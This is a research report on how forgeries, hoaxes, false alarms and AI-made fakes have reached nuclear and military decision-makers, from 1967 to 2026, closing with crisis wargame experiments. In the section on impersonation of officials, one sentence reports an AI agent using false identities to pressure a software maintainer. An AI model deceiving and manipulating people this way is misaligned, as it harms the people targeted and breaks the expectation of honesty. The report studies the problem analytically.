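Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets lied. In *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, an internal CIA study, Ekedahl (1970) noted that Moscow had made similar false claims in October 1966 and February 1967. Egypt and Syria signed their pact about three weeks after the October claim, so the Soviets had some reason to think that such warnings worked. Ekedahl could not establish where the May report came from, but thought the Soviets had more likely disbelieved or invented it than made an honest mistake. Former Soviet officials told Parker in 1990 that nobody had properly evaluated the report in their intelligence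 system, and that senior people believed it because it fitted their view of Israel.

Leonid Brezhnev's secret account to his party does not settle this, but it indicates that Moscow wanted Nasser to mass troops in Sinai to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Bar-Noi analyses a Polish copy of the account in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*. Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, goes much further, claiming that the warning was disinformation meant to provoke an Israeli strike and give Soviet forces a reason to intervene. Elbahtimy doubts this because Egyptian minutes from late May show the Soviet premier telling his visitors that they had achieved enough and should avoid war. The evidence best fits a Soviet government that wanted a limited effect, was either lying or careless, and then lost control of its ally. In an intercepted message that Ekedahl quotes,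 the Soviets urged calm while passing on the warning, but she writes that the Arabs would accept the information and not the advice.

### Curveball and the invasion of Iraq

An Iraqi asylum seeker code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence, the BND, that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. He made it up, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. The BND passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but in 2000 refused its request to interview him. His handler had described him as anti-American and unwilling to talk, according to Kundnani (2011). According to excerpts on 911plus, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the DIA's human intelligence service had made no attempt to validate the reports.

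His story still reached senior American officials. Before October 2002, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. That month, their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, stated that it had them. According to the commission's findings, also on 911plus, reports of mobile factories were instrumental in that change, and the estimate relied primarily on Curveball for them. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq held stockpiles of biological weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute which publishes declassified documents, notes that both major American inquiries traced this claim mainly to Curveball, whose information the CIA had obtained only indirectly.

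Some CIA officers voiced doubts about Curveball. One recalled warning the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and said McLaughlin replied that he hoped it wasn't true. Another described phoning the director, George Tenet, with a warning around midnight before Powell's speech. By this account, Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. McLaughlin and Tenet told the commission that they did not recall the warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. When American officers finally met Curveball after the invasion, they thought he was obviously a fabricator.

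The Curveball case was much less of an influence operation than the 1967 report may have been. According to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*, the CIA's post-war investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress (an exile group) or anybody else had directed him. He had a plausible background and talked to one intelligence service, and rivalry between agencies kept his story from being questioned.

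The invasion of Iraq would probably have gone ahead without Curveball, although Powell would have had a weaker speech and Congress a weaker estimate to read before it authorised force in October 2002. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and the chemical and nuclear claims did not depend on Curveball. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It also blamed analysts' tendency to believe what fitted their theories.

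Estimates of the deaths that followed range from a little over 100,000 to more than half a million. On the higher figures, the Iraq war meets the threshold for a catastrophe without any weapon of mass destruction, though Curveball bears only a small share of the responsibility. In both his case and that of the Soviet report, somebody raised the right objection early enough, but it made no difference because senior people already had reasons to prefer the false version.

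### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

In missile warning cases, by contrast, officials had minutes rather than weeks to check a report, and nobody in charge wanted it to be true.

On 9 November 1979, alarms went off at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and at other American defence sites (UPI, 2019). The computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a technician had loaded a training tape into the live system. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and officials decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

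Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, wrote in an account published 17 years later that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a series of calls about the reported attack in the middle of the night and did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive quotes this account. Its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the defence secretary warned President Carter to expect another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

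The tape is the closest thing in the public record to a forged nuclear attack, because its makers wanted it to look real. The computers reported it as a real attack, and the officers reading them believed it for some minutes. But the tape produced no heat or objects for satellites and radars to detect, so the officers could check those sensors and find no sign of an attack.

On 26 September 1983, a new network of Soviet warning satellites falsely reported an American missile attack. Relations with the United States were already very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether to believe the warning, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained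 that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov could not order a launch, and the officers above him would also have had radar data to consult, so he probably does not deserve sole credit for preventing a war. Most of the details come from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union had collapsed. By his account, he decided by comparing the report with what he thought an attack would look like, and the number of missiles did not match.

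### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already running Operation RYaN, a programme to collect signs of a Western surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for such signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in. An intelligence service can therefore mislead its own leaders even when no enemy is deceiving it.

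Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), which draws on documents released that year, reports that Soviet forces reacted to the exercise as they never had before, and loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft in Eastern Europe. American commanders usually matched such moves, but this time Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against it, and the exercise ended without incident.

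Researchers still disagree about how dangerous this was. A top-secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the report after a 12-year fight, took it as proof that the war scare was real. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. Nate Jones, who edited a book of documents on the exercise, had already answered another sceptic by pointing out that censors had blacked out many of the Soviet preparations listed in the 1990 report and that the fullest British intelligence report remained classified (Jones (2017), in *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening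 Than Many Have Claimed*).

The loaded bombs, which came to light after Miles had published, are hard to reconcile with complete calm. They show that some Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack, but not that the Politburo considered striking first, which is the claim that made the episode famous. The popular story that the world nearly ended in November 1983 goes beyond the evidence. But Able Archer was an ordinary exercise that nobody meant to be mistaken for anything else. A forged order presenting it as cover for a real attack would have reached a government that had told its spies to look for exactly that.

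### Two airliners

Air defence officers have fired because of false beliefs. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and sent radio warnings, which nobody answered. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat, according to the papers of the Navy's inquiry (Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*). Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that his two missiles destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard.

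The crew of the Vincennes believed that the aircraft was descending towards them at fighter speed, but it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The inquiry found that sailors had misread correct data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that Captain Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. The computer had merged the airliner's track with one from another ship, the frigate USS Sides, and given 4474 to an American jet. The answer, "descending, speed 450 knots", was true of the jet. The captain of the Sides had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes's more advanced radar gave its crew better information.

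Even so, the false report may not have changed Rogers's decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the report came after Rogers had permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe thought the crew would have treated the aircraft as a threat even without some of their errors. The gunfight had already made them expect an attack.

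Expectation mattered as much on 8 January 2020, when an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its crews were expecting retaliation. The unit fired two missiles, killing all 176 people aboard (Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*). In Iran's account, the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it, so its radar was misaligned by 105 degrees and the airliner seemed to be coming from a direction where no airliner should be. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the crew could not reach their command centre and fired without approval. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

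Canadian investigators thought this account blamed the operator too much. They argue in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a working chain of command would have noticed a 105-degree error, and that such a unit should never have been operating alone. The crew lacked other people with other sensors who could have corrected them. Neither shooting led to a wider war, although Iran's government maintained, much as Jervis's work on misperception would predict, that the Americans had destroyed Flight 655 on purpose.

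### Why the absence of nuclear use proves little

False information has helped to start two conventional wars and has led air-defence crews to shoot down two airliners, killing 466 people, but no government has ever used a nuclear weapon because of it. This may be partly because nuclear officers could check a second type of sensor, which the air-defence crews could not. Nuclear officers also dreaded the action that the false report called for, whereas Nasser and the Bush administration had their own reasons to act. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nuclear command resists deception.

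The number of cases is very small. If each serious false alarm had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a launch, ten such alarms would still all pass without one about 35 per cent of the time. Being 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 per cent would take about 300 alarms without a launch. There may have been that many if minor alerts are counted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts "are not a rare occurrence". But most minor alerts never reach anyone who could order a launch, so they are weak evidence of what that person would do.

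Governments keep many of these cases secret, so their number is uncertain. A month before the training-tape alarm, a warning system reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, and Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, wondered how to use his "remaining four or five minutes". National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) first published the records of that morning, more than 40 years later. Russia, China, India and Pakistan have released much less than the United States. Governments hide smaller failures too. Iran admitted to shooting down Flight 752 only after Canada had announced that an Iranian missile was responsible (Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*). Historians probably miss a larger share of deliberate lies, because they can count only the ones that somebody exposed.

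The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had set off a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so anyone able to look back will find no such war on record, whether the risk was high or low. This bias matters less for smaller disasters. A single mistaken nuclear strike would have left many witnesses, so the fact that none has happened is some evidence that the risk of one was low.

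The main weakness of the nuclear accidents as evidence about deception is that nobody designed them to be believed. Petrov's computer showed five missiles, when a forger who had read about Soviet doctrine would have shown hundreds. The training tape ran on an ordinary day in 1979, with no superpower crisis to make an attack plausible, and nobody was jamming the satellites that disproved it. Hoaxers have deliberately targeted officials since 2008, but not, on the public evidence, through a missile-warning system. In one respect, the accidents make deception look easier than it would be. Sunlight triggered the Soviet satellites without anyone's effort, and the NORAD technician was already sitting at the computer, which an outsider would have had to break into.

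## Recent hoaxes, impersonations and wartime disinformation that reached officials

On the evening of 28 November 2008, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. Gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, in an attack that killed 172 people and that India blamed on a Pakistani militant group. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against those responsible. Mukherjee denied making the call, and the American ambassador in Delhi concluded he was telling the truth. Few publicly known cases, if any, come closer to the scenarios that worry nuclear analysts, because the hoax reached the president of a nuclear-armed state during a crisis and his armed forces responded to it.

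### The call to Zardari

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn published the fullest account a week later, after speaking to political, diplomatic and security officials. Under Pakistan's normal procedure, staff would have taken down the caller's number and message, consulted the foreign ministry and the high commission, and then rung back. Because of the tension over Mumbai, senior members of the president's staff skipped these steps and put the caller through. Zardari took a conciliatory tone, which the caller ignored. By the end of the call, many people in the president's office believed India was preparing for war.

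The government acted on that belief overnight. Officials advised the prime minister to return from Lahore at once. They sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to fetch the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who already had a seat on a commercial flight that evening. The air force went to its highest alert, and on Saturday morning its fighters patrolled with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

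The truth came out because Pakistani officials also phoned Washington. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had threatened Pakistan. He replied that he had spoken only to Qureshi, and cordially, which Qureshi confirmed at a press conference on Saturday. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax call, the alarm had died down. Qureshi had been in Delhi on Friday and had talked to the real Mukherjee that evening, so Zardari's staff might have exposed the impostor by phoning their own foreign minister.

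The caller also tried to reach Rice, again posing as Mukherjee, but American identity checks stopped him. The contrast with Islamabad suggests that his success depended less on his acting than on whether staff followed their own rules, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody in Washington was expecting an attack that night.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim* reports that Mukherjee said he had first heard of the call from "third countries" and accused Pakistan of leaking the story to distract attention from its citizens' part in the attack. Pakistan's information minister maintained that the call had come from a "verified" number at the Indian foreign ministry. Indian officials told the Americans that the call had not come from any of the ministry's phones, and hinted that somebody had faked the caller ID.

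An Indian diplomat then made matters worse, according to American embassy cables obtained by WikiLeaks and described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. On 1 December she told the embassy that Mukherjee had indeed called Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and she withdrew her statement on 3 December. The American ambassador, David Mulford, suspected that she had misinterpreted notes that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. The scare in Islamabad lasted about a day, but American diplomats needed five days to get a consistent answer from Delhi. In the meantime, Rice had cut short a trip to Europe to visit both capitals.

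Who made the call is still in dispute. Some Pakistani officials blamed someone inside the Indian ministry. A year later Dawn named Omar Saeed Shaikh, a militant whom Pakistan was holding for the killing of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and reported that he had used a mobile phone in his prison cell. If that is right, the case looks like an attempt at catalytic war. It would also weaken the argument that such a person would lack the access to attempt one, because Shaikh had no access until the president's staff gave it to him.

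Mukherjee's accusation is a reason for some caution, because Pakistani officials gained from presenting India as the aggressor. But Rice's midnight call and the separate hoax calls to the State Department, which the cables also record, suggest that the alarm was genuine. It is harder to tell how much the hoax changed, because the air force might have raised its alert that weekend anyway. Every step Pakistan took was defensive and easy to reverse, but India could have read armed patrols and talk of troop movements as preparations for war. On 29 November India's foreign secretary assured Mulford that nobody on his side was mobilising, so a spiral of mutual escalation had not begun by then.

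### Public threats in 2016 and 2022

After the hoax, Pakistan added checks to calls between leaders, but these did not cover what ministers read online. On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the job in May. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

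Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the story was "entirely false", according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* says Asif deleted the tweet and warns that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. There was no such standoff in 2016, Asif could not order a launch by himself, and there is no report that either country's forces did anything. The episode shows that a senior minister in a nuclear state could believe a crude forgery and threaten another country within minutes of reading it, but tweeting a threat is a much smaller step than ordering an attack.

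Meyer also describes a false story from August 2016 that the United States had moved its nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. After the attempted coup in Turkey, experts had publicly argued for withdrawing the weapons, which made the story plausible. Governments usually refuse to confirm or deny where nuclear weapons are, so it is hard for them to correct such a lie even when they spot it at once.

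In October 2022, genuine Russian officials used genuine channels to spread the false claim that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", so authenticating the callers would not have helped. Russian forces were retreating in southern Ukraine when state media reported on 23 October that the bomb was almost finished. CSIS's *Six Days in October* follows the campaign day by day. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts that day, and the chief of the General Staff made more calls the next day. President Putin repeated the claim on the 26th, the day he oversaw an annual nuclear exercise. The warnings stopped abruptly after the 28th.

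The American, British and French governments rejected the claim as "transparently false" the day they heard it, but it still troubled them because they did not know why Russia was making it. They had already been planning for a possible Russian nuclear strike, and some officials feared that Moscow wanted a pretext for one. Two days into the campaign, President Biden said he did not know whether it was a false-flag operation.

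CSIS lists five possible motives: preparing to use a nuclear weapon, threatening to use one, rallying Russians behind the war, distracting from something else, or sincerely believing that the bomb existed. It finds a nuclear threat a comparatively unconvincing explanation, since Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. This counts somewhat against Polina Sinovets's view that the aim was intimidation. Sincere belief fits much of the evidence. If that was the motive, the deceived officials were in Moscow, and a quick Western denial would have done little to change their minds. The United States seems to have allowed for this possibility. It responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, without bomber patrols or missile tests, which a frightened government could have mistaken for an attack.

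### India and Pakistan in May 2025

When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, social media and television on both sides carried false stories throughout, including made-up reports of victories, some of them created with AI. Terrorists had killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people died.

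Researchers disagree sharply about how much the false stories mattered. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) writes that AI-enabled disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict and possibly a nuclear confrontation. SIPRI had warned in June 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related sites and third-party disinformation "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" (ThePrint, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*).

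Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, concludes that the cyber hostilities between India and Pakistan "did not contribute to the military escalation". His commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, discusses false stories as well as hacking. The false stories included a deepfake of India's foreign minister and a claim that Pakistani hackers had shut down 70 per cent of India's power grid.

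Neither side of this argument offers much proof. Wan names no commander who believed a fake and no order that followed from one. Patil does not say how he knows what commanders believed, and he writes mainly about Pakistani falsehoods, though he also criticises Indian television channels for broadcasting false claims. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of mass destruction* quotes an analysis according to which the campaigns were meant to push both governments into more belligerent positions, but this describes only their purpose. The best-documented effect is modest. India's chief of defence staff said his forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news.

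In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary tries to establish what happened hour by hour. In his account, official statements look more dangerous than anonymous fakes. Pakistan appears to have launched drones at India on the night of 7 May but publicly denied it. India replied the next morning by hitting air-defence sites. Because of the false denial, Pakistanis saw this as a fresh attack rather than a limited response, and some members of the elite complained in private that their government should already have struck back.

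At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed on Indian soil. There is no evidence that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of a real Indian strike. India did hit an air base near the Pakistani capital about 45 minutes later. If the spokesman was sincere, Pakistani officers were acting on a false belief at the most dangerous point in the crisis, though nobody has shown that an outsider planted it.

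A rumour that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills looks more alarming. Clary traces it to false reports of radiation leaks and to ambiguous videos, at least one of which came from a different conflict. The Indian Air Force had denied the strike by 12 May. Pakistan's military could inspect the site itself, so the rumour was more likely to mislead Indians, foreigners and the Pakistani public than the officers in charge of the weapons.

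Indian television also ran an invented story about an attack on Karachi. According to an Indian journalist whom Clary cites, a Pakistani officer used the military hotline on 10 May to raise fears of an imminent strike on the city's port. The Indian navy's real manoeuvres in the western Indian Ocean, meant to show that it could attack, explain the call at least as well as the false story does.

American officials grew worried on the morning of 9 May because of new intelligence, which they have not described, rather than social media. Vice-President Vance phoned India's prime minister that day. The next morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls nuclear weapons. Within three hours the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had written the 2016 tweet, said that no meeting was planned. India's army chief later said that Pakistan had raised no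 nuclear threat in the hotline talks, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash*.

Clary concludes that both governments calibrated their attacks with some care, although each sometimes surprised the other. Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* quotes a similar SIPRI finding from June 2026, that both sides "took deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level". On this evidence, Patil is closer to the truth about the fakes in May 2025, and Wan's warning is best read as being about the next crisis. Governments' own lies were an exception, because they did make a limited reply look like aggression.

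### Imitations of foreign and American officials

The ceasefire depended on telephone calls in which Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief and India's foreign minister, and each side had to trust his account of what the other would accept. The following month, somebody used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. The State Department warned its embassies in a cable dated 3 July, and an American official described the attempts as unsuccessful. If the impersonator had called Islamabad during the fighting, officials there would have been expecting to hear from Rubio.

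In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call, and the State Department soon confirmed that the man was not Kuleba. In spring 2025 someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted senators, governors and business leaders, some of whom heard a voice like hers. In May 2025 the FBI warned of a wider campaign in which people posing as senior officials sent texts and AI-generated voice messages, often to get into their targets' accounts.

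The false Kuleba held Cardin's attention for part of one conversation. Cardin caught him because of what he asked, not because of any flaw in the picture. A senator has no authority over weapons, but the question about missiles shows that at least one impostor wanted to hear about their use. No known decision about weapons followed from any of these attempts. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

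### The 2026 war with Iran

AI-made fakes became far more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) reports that they drew tens of millions of views in less than two weeks. They showed missiles raining on Tel Aviv, captured American soldiers and a burning embassy. A publication linked to the Iranian government posted a fake satellite image of damage to an American base in Bahrain. *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that a Russia-aligned network forged a warning from Israeli intelligence telling Israelis abroad to be careful in public or stay indoors.

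Most of this material was aimed at the public, and much of it had no proven link to any government, but senior officials did see some of it. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both cited footage that appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire as an example of Iranian fakery (PolitiFact's *How Iran conducts influence operations*). They could ask the navy whether it was real.

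Dan Scavino, a White House deputy chief of staff, posted an AI-made video of cardboard copies of Iran's new supreme leader rolling off a production line, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026). He evidently meant it as a joke, so it gives little support to the claim in AI Frontiers that AI images have misled the leaders of nuclear powers. But leaders rarely explain what they believed when they shared something, so cases in which they were deceived may have gone unrecorded.

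The National also reports that an AI mock-up of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain turned out to match the real damage. Anyone who dismissed the mock-up because it was AI-generated would have been wrong about the damage. Jeremy Binnie, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the newspaper that the US government had effectively asked satellite companies not to release images of the war, which left outsiders without one of their main ways to check.

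The forgery that spread furthest among politicians was a one-sentence text statement. On the morning of 5 August 2026, an anonymous account in India posted a statement attributed to Ahmad Vahidi, commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Iran would keep working on nuclear weapons as long as the United States and Israel had them. There is no evidence that Vahidi said it. Myers, Bergman and Fassihi traced its spread for The New York Times in *How false nuclear claim about Iran ricocheted from India to Washington*. A second Indian account repeated it, followed by an Israeli account called Mossad Commentary, which has no known connection to the intelligence agency. Israel's Channel 14 presented it as Iran's first public admission that it was building a bomb.

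Less than three hours later, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited the statement in a speech at the national cemetery. Stephen, in *From India to Israel to US*, quotes him as saying that "we heard today" the commander declare Iran's intention. Netanyahu's spokesman did not explain how the statement got into the speech. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, reposted the claim and wrote that Iran was finally admitting the obvious, according to Hindustan Times' *Fake Iran nuke claim from Indian X account jolted Netanyahu*. A US senator also shared it, and Fox News discussed it on air.

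The false quotation took about four days to correct. Ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu, Fox News* (2026) questioned it on 9 August, the day Iran's foreign ministry denied it. Waltz deleted his post without explanation, and Fox News told viewers that the quotation was "unverified and inaccurate". The original post carried an AI-generated picture of a mushroom cloud, but there is no sign that the politicians shared the picture or needed it to be convinced. By the time the quotation reached them, a television channel had vouched for it and several accounts had repeated it, so it seemed to have been confirmed several times.

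The timing was sensitive because three days earlier, Trump had said that he was halting all attacks on Iran to give peace talks a chance. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Myers and colleagues that somebody had "clearly crafted" the quotation to damage the talks. He may be right, but the author is unknown, and no one has linked the quotation to a military order. The forgery gave Netanyahu a line for a speech but did not change his opinion, since he had been saying for years that Iran wanted a bomb.

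### From believing to acting

Officials in these cases often believed a false message, or at least repeated it, without changing any decision about weapons.

| Case | Who believed it | What followed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | The president's office | Highest air force alert, armed patrols | About 24 hours |
| Invented Israeli threat, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | A nuclear threat on Twitter | One day after the tweet |
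| "Dirty bomb", 2022 | No Western government; perhaps Russian leaders | Western warnings and diplomacy | Same-day rejection in the West; unknown in Moscow |
| False Kuleba, 2024 | A US senator, briefly | He ended the call | Soon after the call |
| Imitation of Wiles, 2025 | Unclear | A federal investigation | Unknown |
| Imitation of Rubio, 2025 | Nobody, according to a US official | A warning to embassies | Weeks until the warning |
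| Fakes in the India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | Part of the public; no official on record | Military time spent on rebuttals | By 12 May for the Kirana Hills rumour |
| False Vahidi quotation, 2026 | Apparently Netanyahu and two US politicians | A speech and social media posts | About four days |

Only the 2008 call is known to have changed what armed forces did. It completed the first three of the five steps from a lie to the use of a weapon: the false message reached the president, his staff believed it, and nobody corrected it before the fighters took off. The sequence stopped at the fourth step because Pakistan's leaders chose an alert and phone calls over an attack.

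A president with seven minutes to respond to a missile warning could not have waited for any of the dated corrections in the table, including the Western governments' same-day rejection. But a threatening call or a newspaper story does not by itself force a decision within minutes, and when a crisis builds over several days, a correction within 24 hours can still arrive in time. The 2008 correction did because the United States had working lines to both governments and chose to use them in the middle of the night. Two countries without such an intermediary might have needed longer.

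None of the deceivers is known to have combined a forged message with a false sensor reading. Wan notes that cyber operations during the war in Ukraine have set off false missile alarms, but describes none that led anyone to fire. A hoax call like the one to Zardari would be much harder to dismiss if an alarm sounded at the same time.

Like the older cases, these are only the ones that somebody exposed. Staff who hang up on an impostor have little reason to tell a newspaper, so there must be many more failed attempts. Zardari's case became public only because Pakistani officials talked to journalists, and a leak revealed the American side.

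## Wargames and simulated crises, with human and AI players

A crisis wargame lets researchers put many groups of people through the same emergency and compare what they do. They can't rerun a real event, such as the hoax call to President Zardari, with a different message or a calmer staff. Players take roles such as head of state or defence minister, read a briefing, argue about it and agree on a response. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designs such games, told The Record that hers are more like a National Security Council discussing what to do than like moving model tanks across a map.

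Organisers can turn a game into an experiment by varying one fact in the briefing and keeping everything else the same. They randomly assign teams to different versions of the briefing, called treatments, and record each team's choices from a fixed list of actions. If teams with one version choose force more often, the change in the briefing is the likely reason. Surveys and notes of the discussion help explain the teams' choices.

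Organisers can use a game to study influence by misleading human players about the facts, giving them advice from an AI model, or letting models make the decisions without any people. Findings from one design do not carry over to another. For example, a model's choice of a nuclear strike in a game does not show that the model could persuade a person to order one.

### Cyber weapons and weaknesses in nuclear command

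For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent were nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and, according to the briefing, was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. No opponent responded to their moves, which kept the games comparable.

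The treatments concerned nuclear command, control and communications. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Some learned from their intelligence service that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Other teams had both the weapon and this vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
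|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only the cyber weapon and three with both used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why no team without a cyber weapon used a nuclear one.

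Fear of being hacked did not push teams into striking first. Many players whose team had only the weakness said it made them more cautious, because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. But many teams (Schneider and colleagues do not say how many) also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders decide to launch, known as pre-delegation, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a false report of a network attack might be enough to start a nuclear war.

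The players' information was true within the game and they had no reason to doubt the organisers' cards, so the experiment did not test whether officials would spot a forgery. It can show how people act once they believe a report, because a forged card could have had the same wording. Teams that believed they had an advantage acted more boldly than teams that believed they had a weakness. Officials may therefore need to check good news about their own weapons as carefully as alarming news about an enemy's.

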